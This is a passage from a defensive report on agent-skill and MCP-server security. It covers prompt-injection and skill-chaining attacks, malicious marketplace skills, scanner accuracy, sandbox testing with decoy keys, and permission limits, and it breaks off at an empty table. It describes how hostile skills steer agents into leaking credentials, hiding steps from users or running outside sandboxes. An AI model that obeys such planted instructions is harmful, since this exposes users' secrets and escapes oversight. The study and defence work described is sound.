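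Tools that work well on their own can also confuse an agent about the state of its work. Microsoft describes an agent that can reach GitHub through a browser, a terminal and an MCP server. Switching to another branch (a parallel version of the project) in the browser doesn't switch it in the terminal, so the agent may edit the wrong version. Tool names also clash. Microsoft's survey found 32 servers with a tool called "search".

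### Skills that are harmless alone and harmful together

Two skills can each do what they promise and still leak data when an agent uses both. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup skill that copies login keys into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public site, on the assumption that they are only diagnostic files. An attacker could cause the leak with a web page containing instructions for the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill. It could also happen without an attacker if the user asked for a backup and then for help with a bug.

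The researchers searched 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories for such combinations and found two, which they confirmed with demonstration attacks. One linked a skill that retrieves conversation history to another that sends Slack messages. The other combined a feed monitor with a login-diagnosis skill and could disclose an access token. The paper reports no victims. The search could detect only certain kinds of link, and people also install skills from less popular sources.

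Attackers can also deliberately exploit combinations of skills. Gandhi and colleagues describe CompoSkill, an attack that uses prompt injection to make an agent run several skills in a harmful order, even though each skill had passed a marketplace's security check. In another attack, ColluSkill, the attacker writes all the skills and divides the harmful behaviour among them. Checking each skill separately gives limited protection against either attack.

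Testing every combination of skills is impractical, since just twenty skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The pairs to test first are those in which one skill reads private data and the other can send data out, especially if they share a folder. A tester can put a fake key where the first skill will read it, give the agent a task that needs both skills, and watch whether the key leaves the computer. Tasks that use one skill at a time would not reveal this problem.

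### Behaviour that tests miss

A test that finds no unwanted actions can still miss rare ones. If none occur in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an unwanted action that happens once in 1,000 runs.

A few trials are especially weak evidence that a repair has worked. Gandhi and colleagues proposed fixes for 55 weaknesses and replayed each attack three times. For 47 of the weaknesses, the fix stopped all three attempts without breaking the skill's normal use. But an attack that still worked in one of three attempts on average would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

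These calculations assume that the test runs resemble real use. That assumption fails if a skill misbehaves only under a condition that the tests don't include. The health-statistics skill that VirusTotal found gave a false malaria figure only for Nigeria, so a thousand test requests about other countries would all have passed. A skill might likewise act only after a certain date, on a company's computers or when it finds a real password, and repeating the same tasks won't reveal this. The tester has to vary the conditions, for instance by changing the computer's clock, the user name and the files on the disk, though this covers only the conditions that someone thought of.

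A skill can also change after the test. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a website for agents, that tells the agent to check the site regularly and replace the skill's instructions with any newer version. A test of that skill covers only the instructions the site provided on the day of the test.

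## Checking a skill for malicious content before installation

Checks for malicious content have to come before quality tests, because a quality test lets an agent run the skill and a malicious skill can do damage on its first run. The easiest checks don't require running the skill. The user looks into who published it, reads its files and runs one or more scanners on the folder. If the skill still looks acceptable, an agent can try it in a sandbox that holds only fake credentials.

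Every check misses some kinds of malicious content. The table's rows on the three kinds of scanner follow *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source and history | An impostor, a copied project, an account that has changed hands | Hostile code from an honest author's stolen account |
| Full reading | Steps that don't fit the skill's purpose, even in plain language | What a compiled program does, or what a linked page will contain next week |
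| Antivirus and reputation services | Known malware and web addresses with a bad record | Harmful instructions in prose, excessive access |
| Static scanner | Risky patterns, such as code that reads passwords | Whether the skill has a good reason for them |
| Language-model scanner | Instructions that don't match the stated purpose | What the skill does when it runs |
| Sandbox run | The files, commands and network addresses that the skill uses | Anything that the run doesn't trigger |

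### The source and its history

If a skill claims to come from a company, the user should start at the company's own website and follow its link to the code. That step would have exposed the postmark-mcp package. For a skill by an individual, the repository's history shows how old the project is, who has changed it and whether it copies someone else's.

A skill's popularity is a poor substitute for checking it. In a campaign called TrojanPony, attackers copied well-known skills for Claude Code, added words such as "improved" and kept most of the original functions. On Windows, the copies also installed a program that steals passwords. By November 26, 2026, the security company AIR had found the malware in 487 public repositories, according to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超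 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) that five of the repositories had 2,482 GitHub stars between them, and that AIR suspects the attackers inflated the count.

Comparing a copy with the original project would have raised doubts about most of these repositories, but it would not have helped with the 20 that belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen.

Another risk to check for is an abandoned GitHub account, because skills can be taken over in the same way as MCP servers. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills on two marketplaces that linked to seven vulnerable repositories. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers registered the old account names so that attackers could not.

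Many repositories are young and have no stars, so these traits alone are not suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues compared 1,500 randomly chosen repositories with repositories containing skills that scanners had flagged, and found no clear difference in size, age, activity or popularity. Most of the flagged skills were probably harmless, though, so the comparison doesn't show how well these traits would identify real attacks.

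### Reading the instructions and scripts

The reader should open every file in a plain text editor, which shows HTML comments, and scroll past any blank lines to the end. It helps to note what the skill reads, where it sends data and what it downloads, and to compare each with the skill's stated purpose.

Harmful steps can look like routine ones. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, describe three skills that were available on public marketplaces:

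- A skill for preparing software releases gathered every file likely to hold keys or passwords and uploaded them to "team shared storage" without asking the user.
- A skill for running coding agents told users to install a "driver package". An encoded line in the set-up instructions downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it.
- A stock-analysis skill sent all its requests through a proxy server, whose address and password were in the text. Whoever ran the proxy could read the requests and alter the replies.

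The attack in the stock-analysis skill was a single line of configuration that pointed to a stranger's proxy. The skill ran no suspicious command and opened no private file, but a careful reader could catch the attack by asking why a stock tool needs that proxy.

Careful readers can still disagree about whether a skill is malicious. In the paper, two researchers with three and five years of experience in computer security independently read 359 flagged skills in full. They classed 131 as malicious, 27 as false alarms and 80 as offensive security tools, which are built for attacking systems but don't attack their own user. They could not agree on the other 121, a third of the total. Someone without that experience would probably be unsure at least as often.

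Reading also fails with compiled programs, which contain machine code instead of text. The TrojanPony skills included a genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, alongside a malicious library file that the updater loaded when it started. Nobody could have found the malware by reading SKILL.md. But a skill for a coding agent has no obvious need for a text editor's updater, and a user can reasonably reject any skill that contains or requires a program that its purpose doesn't explain.

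### Static and language-model scanners

A static scanner compares a skill's files with a list of risky patterns. This is fast, and *SkillsMetric* (2026) reports that its scanner checks more than 100 skills a second. Accuracy depends on the kind of pattern. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked the findings of a static scanner for MCP servers by hand and found an overall precision of 56%. Precision was between 79% and 93% for narrow patterns, such as a dependency with no fixed version, but fell to between 17% and 24% for patterns that depended on what the code later did with a value, such as whether text ended up in a system command.

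A reviewer usually can't tell whether a skill is malicious from a single action. A password manager and a password thief both read passwords, so the reviewer has to check what the software does with them afterward.

A language-model scanner asks a model to judge the skill's text, so it can take the skill's purpose into account. It is slower and more expensive than static analysis. *SkillsMetric* estimates that it scans about one skill a second, and proposes using it only for the roughly 2% of skills that static analysis can't confidently classify, which would cut the cost about fiftyfold. However, the model would then never read the skills that static analysis had wrongly cleared.

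A scanner's detection rate can vary widely between test collections. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the static version of Cisco's Skill Scanner on three collections. It caught 71.3% of the malicious skills in one, 25.7% in another, and 7.2% in the third, which contains the 157 malicious skills confirmed in the study of 98,380 skills. Adding a small language model raised the detection rate on the third collection to 81.5%, but also raised the share of harmless skills flagged from 4.4% to 26.4%.

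*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers who can test a skill against a static scanner before publishing it can often evade that scanner. Passing several scanners is also weak evidence that a skill is safe. On November 26, skills.sh still listed a TrojanPony skill with a "pass" from three security services. According to IT之家, nobody had submitted the skill's malicious files to VirusTotal.

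### How little the scanners agree on ClawHub

ClawHub runs several scanners on every skill, so they can be compared on the same material. Koc and colleagues published the results for 67,453 skills as of May 31, 2026. The three scanners were VirusTotal, a static scanner, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that judges a skill's instructions and the access it requests, partly with a language model. The researchers counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious.

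| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share flagged of the 206 skills with a final verdict of "malicious" |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.75% | 72.8% |
| Static scanner | 6.57% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.71% | 6.8% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the registry. All three flagged only 468, or 0.69% of all skills. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner.

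SkillSpector accounts for much of that last figure, because it flagged nearly half of the registry, including 26,527 skills that no other scanner flagged. But the other two scanners, VirusTotal and the static scanner, rarely agreed either. 586 skills were flagged by both, which is 6.5% of those flagged by at least one of the two. If their flags were independent, they would still have had about 340 in common.

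Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they examine different things, and the table supports this. VirusTotal searches for malware in the bundled files, while SkillSpector's warnings mostly concern how much a skill could do with its access. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got a SkillSpector risk score of 100 because it uses the notes application's login. The registry rated it clean because its behavior is openly disclosed. For such a skill, SkillSpector's flag describes the risk a user accepts by installing it and is not a finding of malicious intent.

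ClawHub's final verdict was clean for 61.9% of the skills, suspicious for 37.8% and malicious for 0.3%. The verdict is a model's judgement, so it cannot be treated as ground truth for grading the scanners. For 99.6% of the skills, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced it after receiving the three scanners' results and information about the skill's origin. VirusTotal's 72.8% may therefore partly reflect GPT-5.5's reliance on VirusTotal. Of the 206 skills judged malicious, 50 had not been flagged by any scanner.

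"Malicious" also covers breaches of the registry's policy. For example, one of the 206 skills openly offers to get a browser past websites' bot defences, which may harm the websites but not necessarily the person who installs the skill.

*After the Party* (2026) compared ClawHub's three scanners with a separate reference of 276 cases. Individual scanners caught between 21.7% and 61.1% of the skills that deserved a flag, and between 50.7% and 74.8% of their flags were right. After weighting, 24.2% of the cases that no scanner had flagged deserved a flag, so a clean result from all three still leaves considerable doubt about a skill. That figure is not an estimate of how many unflagged skills are malicious, because the scanners' flags in this study are overwhelmingly ratings of "suspicious".

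### What the repository adds

A skill that reads cloud passwords and runs commands on remote machines looks alarming by itself but ordinary in the repository of a program for managing cloud servers. Scanners usually inspect the skill without its repository, and Holzbauer and colleagues set out to measure how much that matters.

One study collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. These differences probably reflect the scanners more than the skills, because Cisco's scanner flagged similar shares of skills on ClawHub (16.7%) and Skills.sh (14.0%). Agreement between scanners was low. Of the 27,111 Skills.sh skills that five scanners had all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by exactly one and 33 by all five.

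The researchers then re-examined flagged skills in context:

1. They selected skills that Cisco's scanner had rated a high or critical risk and that GPT-5.3 had also flagged. This produced 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository.
2. They left out ClawHub's skills, which have no GitHub repository to examine, and skills that sat at the top level of a repository. They drew 3,000 pairs at random from the rest and managed to download the repositories for 2,887.
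3. A language model judged whether each skill fitted the project's subject, code and documentation, and whether the project itself looked malicious.

Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check cost about one cent per skill. Two researchers also inspected 18 flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless.

This is good evidence that most scanner alarms are false, even when two tools agree. But 0.52% is not the share of malicious skills, either among all 238,180 or among those flagged. The 15 cases include only skills that matched their project where the project itself looked suspicious, so they exclude any hostile skill slipped into an honest project. The model also read at most 200 lines from SKILL.md and the README, plus 100 lines from each of up to three other files, so it would have missed an instruction placed below hundreds of blank lines. Finding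 all 18 hand-inspected repositories harmless is compatible with a true malicious share of up to about 15%.

Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can build a repository to match the skill. The TrojanPony attackers came close to this by copying real skills and their functions. Repository context is therefore more useful for clearing an honest skill that a scanner has flagged than for catching a careful attacker. When a scanner flags a skill, a user can check whether the flagged behaviour is part of the project's stated purpose.

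### Why most alarms are false when malicious skills are rare

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if nearly all skills are harmless. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, close to the rate of confirmed cases in the study of 98,380 skills. Suppose also, for illustration, that a scanner flags 90% of the malicious skills and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
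|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Harmless | 1,997 | 97,843 | 99,840 |

The scanner raises 2,141 alarms, and 144 of them are right, so its precision is 6.7%. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and malicious share *b*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Better recall hardly raises precision, which would still be only 7.4% if the scanner caught all 160 malicious skills. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more. At a rate of 0.1%, again an assumption, the scanner would raise about 100 false alarms along with the 144 true ones, and precision would rise to about 59%.

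The share of skills that are malicious matters just as much, and it varies by place and time. Koi found that 11.9% of ClawHub's skills were malicious during the ClawHavoc campaign. With the same assumed scanner, 86% of that week's alarms would have been correct. The true malicious share in the larger study may also be several times the confirmed share, which would raise the 6.7% of alarms that are correct there.

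The skills that pass the scan matter more to the person installing one than the skills it flags. One skill in 625 is malicious before the scan, compared with about one in 6,100 among those that pass. The scan therefore makes the user much safer, even though most of the skills it flags are harmless.

*SkillGate* (2026) reports a detector with a recall of 76.9% and a false-positive rate of 1.13% on a test set in which 9.1% of the files were malicious. These figures imply a precision of about 87%. If 160 in 100,000 skills were malicious, the same detector's precision would fall to about 10%.

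Ou and colleagues tested several scanners on the 157 confirmed malicious skills and 299 harmless ones. The last column below applies the rates they measured to the imaginary registry.

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Seconds per skill | Precision at 160 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, static | 7.2% | 4.4% | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Cisco, with language model | 81.5% | 26.4% | 20.1 | 0.5% |
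| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 87.3% | 16.7% | 94.2 | 0.8% |
| SkillLite (the researchers' own) | 73.7% | 4.8% | 19.4 | 2.4% |
| SkillWard | 7.1% | 0.3% | 18.6 | 3.7% |

The scanners that use a language model ran with a small one that fits on a local computer, and they might do better with a stronger model. SkillWard's precision, the highest in the table, is also uncertain. It flagged one of the 299 harmless skills (0.3%), and flagging a second would have roughly halved its precision.

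As with rare unwanted actions, showing that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 harmless skills without a false alarm. Most of the test sets described here have only a few hundred, so the figures published from them can't establish a rate that low.

Requiring two scanners to agree would help if their mistakes were unrelated. Adding a second scanner with the same assumed rates would then leave about 130 true alarms and 40 false ones, a precision of 76%, but would miss 14 more malicious skills. Real scanners share some mistakes, because they all flag legitimate security tools. Two tools had flagged each of the 2,887 cases in the repository study, and nearly all of the cases looked harmless in context. A registry that automatically deletes flagged skills would therefore remove many legitimate ones, so it needs either people to review the alarms or a smaller, curated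 collection.

### Detectors that use attention or special training

Two newer methods try to improve on simply asking a language model about the whole skill. One of them uses attention, the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to a model's next step. Etteib and colleagues reasoned that an injected instruction can work only if it draws the model's attention. Their detector works in two stages:

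1. It splits the skill into pieces, such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A small model reads the whole skill, and the detector averages the attention that each token receives and adds up the averages within each piece.
2. A larger model reads the five pieces with the highest totals and judges whether any of them is malicious.

In a laboratory test with 21 malicious and 120 harmless skills, the detector caught 11 of the malicious ones and raised no false alarms. The test included too few harmless skills to rule out a false-positive rate of 2.5%.

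The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, for an estimated $34. Giving the same larger model the full text of every skill would have cost about $76. The measured saving is therefore about half, less than the order of magnitude claimed in the paper's abstract.

The two authors read 359 skills from this scan and the full-text comparison. Excluding 80 offensive tools and 121 disputed cases, the paper reports a precision of 83% (131 malicious skills out of 158). Precision would be 47% if all the disputed skills were harmless and 90% if they were all malicious.

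The detector found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, while the full-text reading found 81. The detector's advantage was largest for the 82 skills disguised as harmless tools, of which it found 68 and the full-text reading 37. The model may miss a short malicious passage among pages of ordinary documentation. The 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods flagged, so these shares leave out any that both missed and are not recall in the usual sense.

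Most of the 27 false alarms had an understandable cause. Some were triggered by skills that warn users about malware, and others by files with fake keys for testing other scanners.

The other method is to train a small model for the task. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used labelled examples to train a 2-billion-parameter model to score a SKILL.md file for maliciousness. The data came from *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of 9,740 skills, of which 7,505 are malicious. *SkillScreen* tested the model separately on attack types and on skill sources that were absent from the training data.

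| Detector | New attacks: recall | New attacks: false positives | New sources: recall | New sources: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 36.0% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 94.6% | 8.9% | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.5, without examples | 72.1% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| SkillSpector, static | 10.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

SkillScreen recognised new attacks well, but it also flagged unfamiliar harmless skills. One of the new sources contained 90 pairs of skills that differed only in their commands. In each pair, the harmless skill displayed the free disk space and the malicious one deleted files. SkillScreen flagged all 180 skills. GPT-5.5 read the commands and flagged none of the harmless ones. SkillScreen seems to rely partly on what malicious skills in its training data tend to look like, so it may wrongly flag harmless skills in a registry,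 which constantly receives skills from new sources.

The researchers recommend using the detector to decide which skills a person should review. When set to catch 99% of new attacks, it flags around 21% of harmless skills. They calculate that its precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious, is 34% if one skill in ten is malicious and 4.5% if one in a hundred is. At 160 malicious skills in 100,000, precision would be about 0.75%, or one real attack in about 130 alarms. Reviewers could still skip nearly four-fifths of the registry. The detector processes 1,000 skills in about four and a half minutes on part of one graphics processor. It reads only SKILL.md, so it can't detect an attack that exists only in a bundled script.

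### Running the skill in a sandbox with decoy credentials

A sandbox run replaces the question of what the files look like with a record of what they do. The idea is older than skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) mentions Hulk, a system that ran 48,332 browser extensions on specially built web pages, and a 2020 study that did something similar with 30,801 skills for voice assistants. For an agent skill, the procedure is roughly this:

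1. **Build a disposable environment.** Limit its running time, memory and network access, and connect it to no real accounts. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a made-up home folder with project files, passwords and keys that don't work.
2. **Give the agent suitable tasks.** They should match what the skill claims to do, or the agent may never load it. *SkillSentry* (2026) also creates imitation online services for the skill to use, along with tempting files that it has no reason to open.
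3. **Repeat each task without the skill, as in a quality test.** An agent sometimes opens odd files by itself. *SkillSentry* reports an effect only if it is absent from the run without the skill and goes beyond what the skill says it needs.
4. **Record events outside the agent.** The log should show the files, programs and network connections that the operating system handled. The agent's own summary is not enough, because a skill can tell the agent to keep quiet about a step.

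If a fake key leaves the sandbox, the tester has strong evidence of theft and has lost nothing.

SkillDetonate, the sandbox that Ji and colleagues built, follows stolen data more closely. It marks sensitive data when the skill reads it and tracks the data through files, programs, network connections and the model's context. If the skill produces new instructions while it runs, SkillDetonate passes them to the agent in the same session, so that later stages of an attack also take place.

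It detected 97% of attacks on a benchmark of 150 malicious skills, with a false-positive rate of 2%. On malicious skills collected from real marketplaces, it detected 87%. These rates are close to those assumed in the base-rate example, so its precision in that imaginary registry would also be about 7%. However, its alarms are easier to check than a scanner's because a reviewer can look up which file the skill read and where it sent the contents.

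Each sandbox run takes about two and a half minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. That delay is negligible for someone installing a single skill, but checking a registry of 100,000 skills would take one machine about 174 days. Checking the 500 skills a day that people were publishing in February 2026 would take only about 21 hours. Researchers have usually saved time by running only the skills that a static scanner had already flagged, so the sandbox can't catch malicious skills that the scanner missed.

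Koc and colleagues call sandbox testing the most accurate signal available. This is an informed opinion, since their data include no sandbox runs, but SkillDetonate's results are consistent with it.

The main weakness of a sandbox is that it records only what happens during the run. According to Help Net Security, the leading reason SkillDetonate missed real malicious skills was that the agent never carried out the harmful instruction. The agent may have refused it, or the test may not have included the condition that triggers it. *From Instructions to Exploits* therefore doesn't count a refusal or an untriggered condition as evidence of safety. A refusal is a reason for suspicion, since a different model might obey. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) treats the agent's attempt to follow a harmful instruction as evidence even when the sandbox blocks the action, and warns that one clean run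 doesn't show that a skill is harmless.

A clean result also doesn't cover later versions of the skill. Constantin (2026) reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR, the company that uncovered TrojanPony, had earlier built a harmless imitation skill that passed Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners. By AIR's own count, the skill reached 26,000 agents. The scanners were not wrong to pass a harmless skill, but if its author later made it malicious, those agents would already have it installed.

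## Limiting what an installed skill or server can do

Some bad extensions will pass every check, so users also need limits that hold even when an extension is hostile. The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its job requires. The PDF skill from earlier needs to read one folder and write to another, and it doesn't need network access. Under those limits, a hostile version could still put wrong numbers in the tables, but it couldn't copy the user's login keys or send them anywhere.

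Limits on a skill or server have to be enforced outside the language model, because hostile text can override an instruction such as "never open the keys folder". Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, argue that the host is a good place for such controls because it is the last point where software can block a tool call. They found that existing defences mostly focus on individual tools and leave gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply chain.

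### Restricted files and network destinations

A file restriction lets a program read and write only in certain folders. It protects login keys, browser passwords and other projects, and it stops a malicious script from editing a startup file to make itself run again later. But legitimate tools fail when they need a folder that isn't allowed. Anthropic says tools such as npm and the cloud-management programs kubectl and terraform may need extra folders. The restriction also doesn't protect secrets inside an allowed folder, such as a database password in a project's settings file.

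A network allow-list names the addresses a program may contact and blocks all others. It can stop a script from downloading malware or sending stolen data to an attacker's server. It suits an agent that always uses the same few services, but it is hard to write for an agent that does research on the web, because nobody can predict which sites the agent will need.

An allow-list fails when a permitted service accepts data from anyone. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, the agent leaked private data through a public pull request, and most programmers would have GitHub on their list. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found a similar weakness in permissions granted call by call, which can't detect a secret sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination. Strict permissions also blocked some legitimate variations in the arguments.

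File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any keys it can read, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

### Short-lived credentials of narrow scope

File and network limits on a laptop do little to restrict a remote server, because what the server can reach depends largely on the credential the user gives it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends short-lived credentials and describes a scheme in which each tool gets its own token with specific rights, such as read-only access. Someone who steals such a token might be able to read only one repository, for at most an hour. By contrast, the key that GitGuardian found at Smithery gave far more access than its one purpose required.

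A token that expires after an hour lasts long enough to copy most repositories. Narrowing a token's permissions also doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent, because the agent does the harm with its valid token. The user has to set up a separate token for each job, and an overnight task may stop when its token expires.

### A mail agent with access to private code

Suppose a software company has an agent that answers bug reports. It reads the support mailbox, looks for the cause in a private repository and emails a reply to the customer. An attacker writes in about a crash and asks for the company's database settings, supposedly to compare them with his own. If the agent complies, the theft takes three steps:

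1. The agent reads the email, which brings the attacker's request into its context.
2. It opens the settings file in the repository, which brings the database password into its context.
3. It sends the attacker a reply that contains the password.

The agent needs to read mail, open code and send replies every day, so the company can't forbid one of these steps as abnormal. Willison's account of the GitHub leak describes the same combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three blocks this way of stealing data.

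| Ability removed | Why the theft fails | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading incoming mail | The attacker's request never reaches the agent. | Staff must read each report and describe the bug to the agent themselves. |
| Opening the private repository | The agent has no password to send. | The agent can answer only from public documentation, so staff must diagnose most bugs. |
| Sending data out | The password doesn't leave the company. | Staff must check and send every reply, and the agent can't look anything up online. |

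Removing an agent's exposure to untrusted content, its access to private data, or its ability to send data out has to be done completely. Blocking incoming mail isn't enough, because strangers can also reach the agent through a comment in the repository, and a hostile skill contains its own instructions. If the agent loses access to the repository, it could still forward other customers' messages from the mailbox, which is also private data. If outgoing email is blocked, a web request or a call to a remote MCP server can still carry a password. None of the three removals stops an agent with permission to edit the repository from deleting code, which would require read-only access.

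In a small experiment in *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) tested two of these removals on an MCP server they wrote to steal login keys. With no limits, the server sent the key out. When they blocked network access, it could still read the key but couldn't send it. When they also blocked access to the key file, it couldn't read the key.

### Separate agents for separate duties

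The company can keep more of the agent's usefulness by splitting its abilities between two agents. The first has no access to the code. It reads the mail and fills in a form with the product version, the error code and the affected feature, all chosen from fixed lists. The second receives only the form, so it never sees the attacker's words. It searches the repository and writes a diagnosis for a member of staff.

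The fixed lists are essential because a free-text summary from the first agent could pass on the attacker's request. Rostamzadeh and colleagues warn that intermediate results and partial plans can carry an attack from one tool or session to another. But the form leaves out the customer's description, which may contain the detail that explains the bug. The separation also fails if the agents share a folder or load the same hostile skill.

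Anthropic's Claude Code supports part of this arrangement by letting users give each subagent, or helper agent, its own list of tools, so the agent that reads mail doesn't need tools for opening files.

### Human approval of consequential actions

A person can judge things that a fixed rule can't, such as whether they want to make a particular payment or send a particular message. Someone who sees a database password in a reply to a customer will probably stop it. Approval prompts therefore provide protection, especially for actions that are hard to undo.

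Approval prompts work less well when there are many of them, because of consent fatigue. The approval screen may also be incomplete, since nothing in MCP requires it to match the text that the model receives (Rashidi, 2026, *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*).

A host can reduce prompt fatigue by letting routine commands run in a sandbox without asking and prompting only for actions such as sending a message, publishing code, deleting data or spending money. Claude Code's sandbox has a mode like this. Anthropic says users can still require a prompt for specific commands, such as `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. A useful prompt has to show the destination and the full content. Prompts delay work, since an agent working overnight has to wait until morning for an answer.

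### What Claude Code enforces by default

According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and unavailable on native Windows. When a user turns it on, it covers only part of what an extension can run:

| Component | Limits with the sandbox on |
|---|---|
| Shell commands, including scripts that the agent runs from a skill | Can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and folders the user has added. A new network domain needs approval. |
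| Built-in file and web tools | Run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules |
| Local MCP servers | Run outside the sandbox with the user's full access |
| Command hooks | Run outside the sandbox with the user's full access |

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox does not confine a local MCP server, even if the user turned it on because that server seemed suspicious. Sandboxed commands and the agent's built-in tools also follow separate rules, which can be confusing. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder, the built-in Read tool can still open it unless another rule forbids this. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in its sandbox runtime.

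The sandbox has restricted reading less than writing. According to Anthropic's documentation in October 2025, sandboxed commands could read the whole computer except for certain denied directories. Users still have to block the home folder themselves, according to the current documentation. A hostile script in the PDF skill could therefore probably read login keys under the default settings, but it would need approval to send them to a new domain.

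Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside it, the agent may try to run it again outside. In manual mode the user has to approve the retry, unless an existing rule already allows the command. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. Users can change both behaviours in the settings, and organisations can enforce those settings for all their developers.

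On the Pro, Max and Team plans, Anthropic starts sessions in auto mode, in which a separate classifier model, instead of the user, reviews requests for retrying a command outside the sandbox and for the network hosts a command needs. Users see fewer prompts, but the protection depends partly on the classifier's judgement.

In Claude Code, a skill's `allowed-tools` field removes permission prompts for the tools it lists but does not block other tools. A skill that lists only file reading can still include instructions to run a command, and the usual permission rules then apply. To restrict tools, a user has to change the permission settings, add a hook or use a subagent with a limited tool list.

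Two features of the format let a skill do more than give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that a SKILL.md file can contain a command whose output Claude Code inserts before the model reads the skill. This is useful for adding the latest code changes, but the command runs before the model has a chance to refuse it. A skill folder can also include a plugin file that adds hooks and MCP servers, which run outside the sandbox. If the folder belongs to a project, the user must first accept a dialog confirming that they trust the workspace.

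A dishonest author can declare more access than a skill needs or less than it uses, and Badhe and Tiwari list both problems. Understating access makes the skill look harmless, and the author loses nothing by it if the host doesn't enforce the declared permissions.

### AgentBound, a permission system for MCP servers

Researchers have built systems that enforce declared permissions. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a sandbox in which a skill can reach only the resources its author declared. AgentBound does something similar for MCP servers. It uses a manifest that lists the kinds of access a server needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders, environment variables and addresses. The server then runs in a container that blocks access to everything else, and its code doesn't have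 to change.

Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers. In those manifests, 83.1% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables and 74.1% read files. At least 57% therefore needed both files and the network (83.1 + 74.1 − 100), which is enough access to steal data. Listing only kinds of access would do little to restrain these servers, so most of the protection has to come from naming the exact folders and addresses they can use.

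The reported accuracy of 80.9% for these manifests is based on 21 developer decisions. The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, who accepted 17 and rejected 4. Another 4 were still under discussion, and 71 got no response. In a separate check of 48 servers, the generated manifest exactly matched one written by hand in 28 cases. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would make a server fail rather than expose the user.

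The researchers also tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. It stopped all the attacks involving eight of them, some involving a ninth and none involving the other five. It blocked a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address. It didn't block a time server whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server, because the payment tool contacted only a service it was allowed to use. AgentBound therefore doesn't prevent tool shadowing when the trusted tool already has the permissions the attacker needs.

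Its overhead is small. Starting a server took roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer, and each later operation took less than a millisecond longer on average. However, the container installs the server's package before restricting network access. Packages can run scripts during installation, so a hostile one could contact any address before the limits take effect.

### SkillGuard and SkillScope, two systems for skills

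*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against a skill's manifest. For a shell command, a small helper agent also reads the command and any script it runs to work out what access they need. In one test, a document skill told the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's file. SkillGuard blocked it because the manifest didn't include sending data to the web.

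The researchers tested 50 skills from the Skill-Inject benchmark, each in one version with a hostile instruction that blended in and another with an obvious one. The last column gives success on the user's legitimate task during the attacks that blended in.

| Host and model | Blended attacks, without → with SkillGuard | Obvious attacks, without → with | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with |
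|---|---|---|---|
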